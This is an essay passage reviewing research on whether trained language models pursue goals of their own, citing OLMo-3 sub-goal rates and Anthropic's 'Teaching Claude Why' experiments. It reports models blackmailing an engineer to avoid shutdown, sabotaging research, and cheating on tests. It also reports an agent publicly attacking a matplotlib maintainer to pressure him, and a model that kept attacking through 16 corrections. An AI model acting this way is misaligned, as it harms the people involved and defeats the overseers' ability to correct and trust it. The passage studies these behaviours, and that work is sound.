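With only 76 tasks, one changed answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little. The evidence for the overall fall is stronger, because thirteen tasks that produced an unrequested sub-goal after the first stage no longer did so in the final version, and only three changed the other way. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last stages. The larger model had a higher rate than the smaller one at both stages.

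They attribute the fall to training on sums checked by a program, where a model gains little by seeking resources or avoiding being switched off. Long training on such problems may have made other kinds of response less likely. If so, training a model to run a paperclip factory might produce a very different machine, because extra steel and an owner who never interferes would help it make more paperclips.

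The peak is the least certain part of the result. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit could have cut off some responses before a plan appeared.

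The prompts may also have invited these sub-goals. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that some influential sceptics may disrupt it. The prompt asks how it would respond, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. In another, the model reports to a boss who cares only about results and may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. A person who answered such questions deviously might just be giving the questioner what he seemed to want. The tasks also do not separately check whether the model knows what its users intend. The results are therefore evidence about how training changes a model's inclination to describe certain plans, but they provide little evidence about whether understanding its users' intentions would restrain it.

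### Training a model on reasons

The critics' best experimental support comes from attempts to improve models' conduct by explaining it. In 2025 Anthropic showed that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. The models often recognised what they were doing. In one response, a model called the plan an "ethical gray area" that could count as blackmail, but went ahead because its main goal was to serve American interests, which it could not do once shut down.

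Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three fictional situations designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time before the extra training.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 stories in which an AI faced a temptation similar to the one in the test and did not give in. This had surprisingly little effect. They then trained it on new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its decision, and this worked much better.

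| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, showing good conduct | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a person described a difficult situation, perhaps one where breaking a rule would achieve something reasonable, and the AI, which faced no temptation of its own, gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution,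 a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When they left out that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, using situations unlike the test. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, likewise almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains a model directly on a test can therefore raise its score without changing much else, which makes the test less useful as a warning of misbehaviour.

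In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which included cases of blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not merely memorised the text. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

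Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 could already explain what was wrong with blackmail, and it had been trained on an enormous amount of moral argument. The extra training changed the model itself, strengthening whatever connects those reasons to its decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that a model behaves better once it understands why it should. Similarly, an engineer could rebuild the paperclip machine to care about offices, but this would not show that learning about offices had made it care.

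A defender of the scenario will find the effect of the documents harder to explain away, because most of them only described what Claude is like. The documents may have worked because a language model's conduct depends partly on how it represents the character it is playing. It may blackmail the engineer if it predicts that the AI in a story will behave as AIs do in science fiction, and it may act honestly as Claude if it has been trained on descriptions of Claude as honest. Kutasov and colleagues suspect something like this. The paperclip machine has no such mechanism, since facts about its intended character would only help it predict what its makers wanted. So knowledge of the intended purpose may influence the conduct of language models more directly than Bostrom's argument suggests, though it need not influence every possible mind this way.

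Despite these successes, Anthropic still found some such behaviour in models from six developers when it tested for it in simulations in the summer of 2026. Anthropic also pointed to a real case in which a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations the tests do not cover.

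Mythos 5 could say when an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. It had presumably been trained with methods like those of Kutasov and colleagues, who wrote in May 2026, the month before its release, that Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not prevent reward hacking if other parts of a model's training encouraged it.

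### Whether there is a goal behind the conduct

A model that ignores what its users want does not necessarily have a final goal of its own. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. The model probably cheated because cheating had been rewarded during training, much as someone who has moved house may drive to the old address without wanting to go there. The paperclip machine, by contrast, chooses each action because it expects that action to produce paperclips.

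Some of the findings fit poorly with a fixed final goal. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make them whatever it was called. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?", so it is unclear whose goal an experimenter would be measuring.

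Mythos 5 came closer to single-mindedness, since it kept attacking through 16 corrections. But an explicit prohibition in its notes usually stopped it, even though the attack remained just as useful for completing the task. A machine whose only final goal was to capture the data would have obeyed only if it expected to lose the data by disobeying. Mythos 5 behaved more like a system with a strong tendency to finish its task and a competing tendency to follow clear orders, in which the information about a real person had too little influence to stop the attack. In the shop trials, too, models given the same instruction to make money differed in how far they would go to make it. The studies of coherence found that models' preferences were only partly consistent.

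A hidden final goal could still produce all of this. A model with such a goal might follow prohibitions while it thought someone was watching, and it would look the same as a model with no lasting goal. Its private reasoning is useful evidence, but it is the model's own account, and researchers have no sure way to check it. Alparslan and colleagues similarly note that the falling rates in OLMo-3 could mean that the model reasons less deceptively or only that it writes down less of its deceptive reasoning. They recommend examining the model's internals at the stages where its behaviour changed most.
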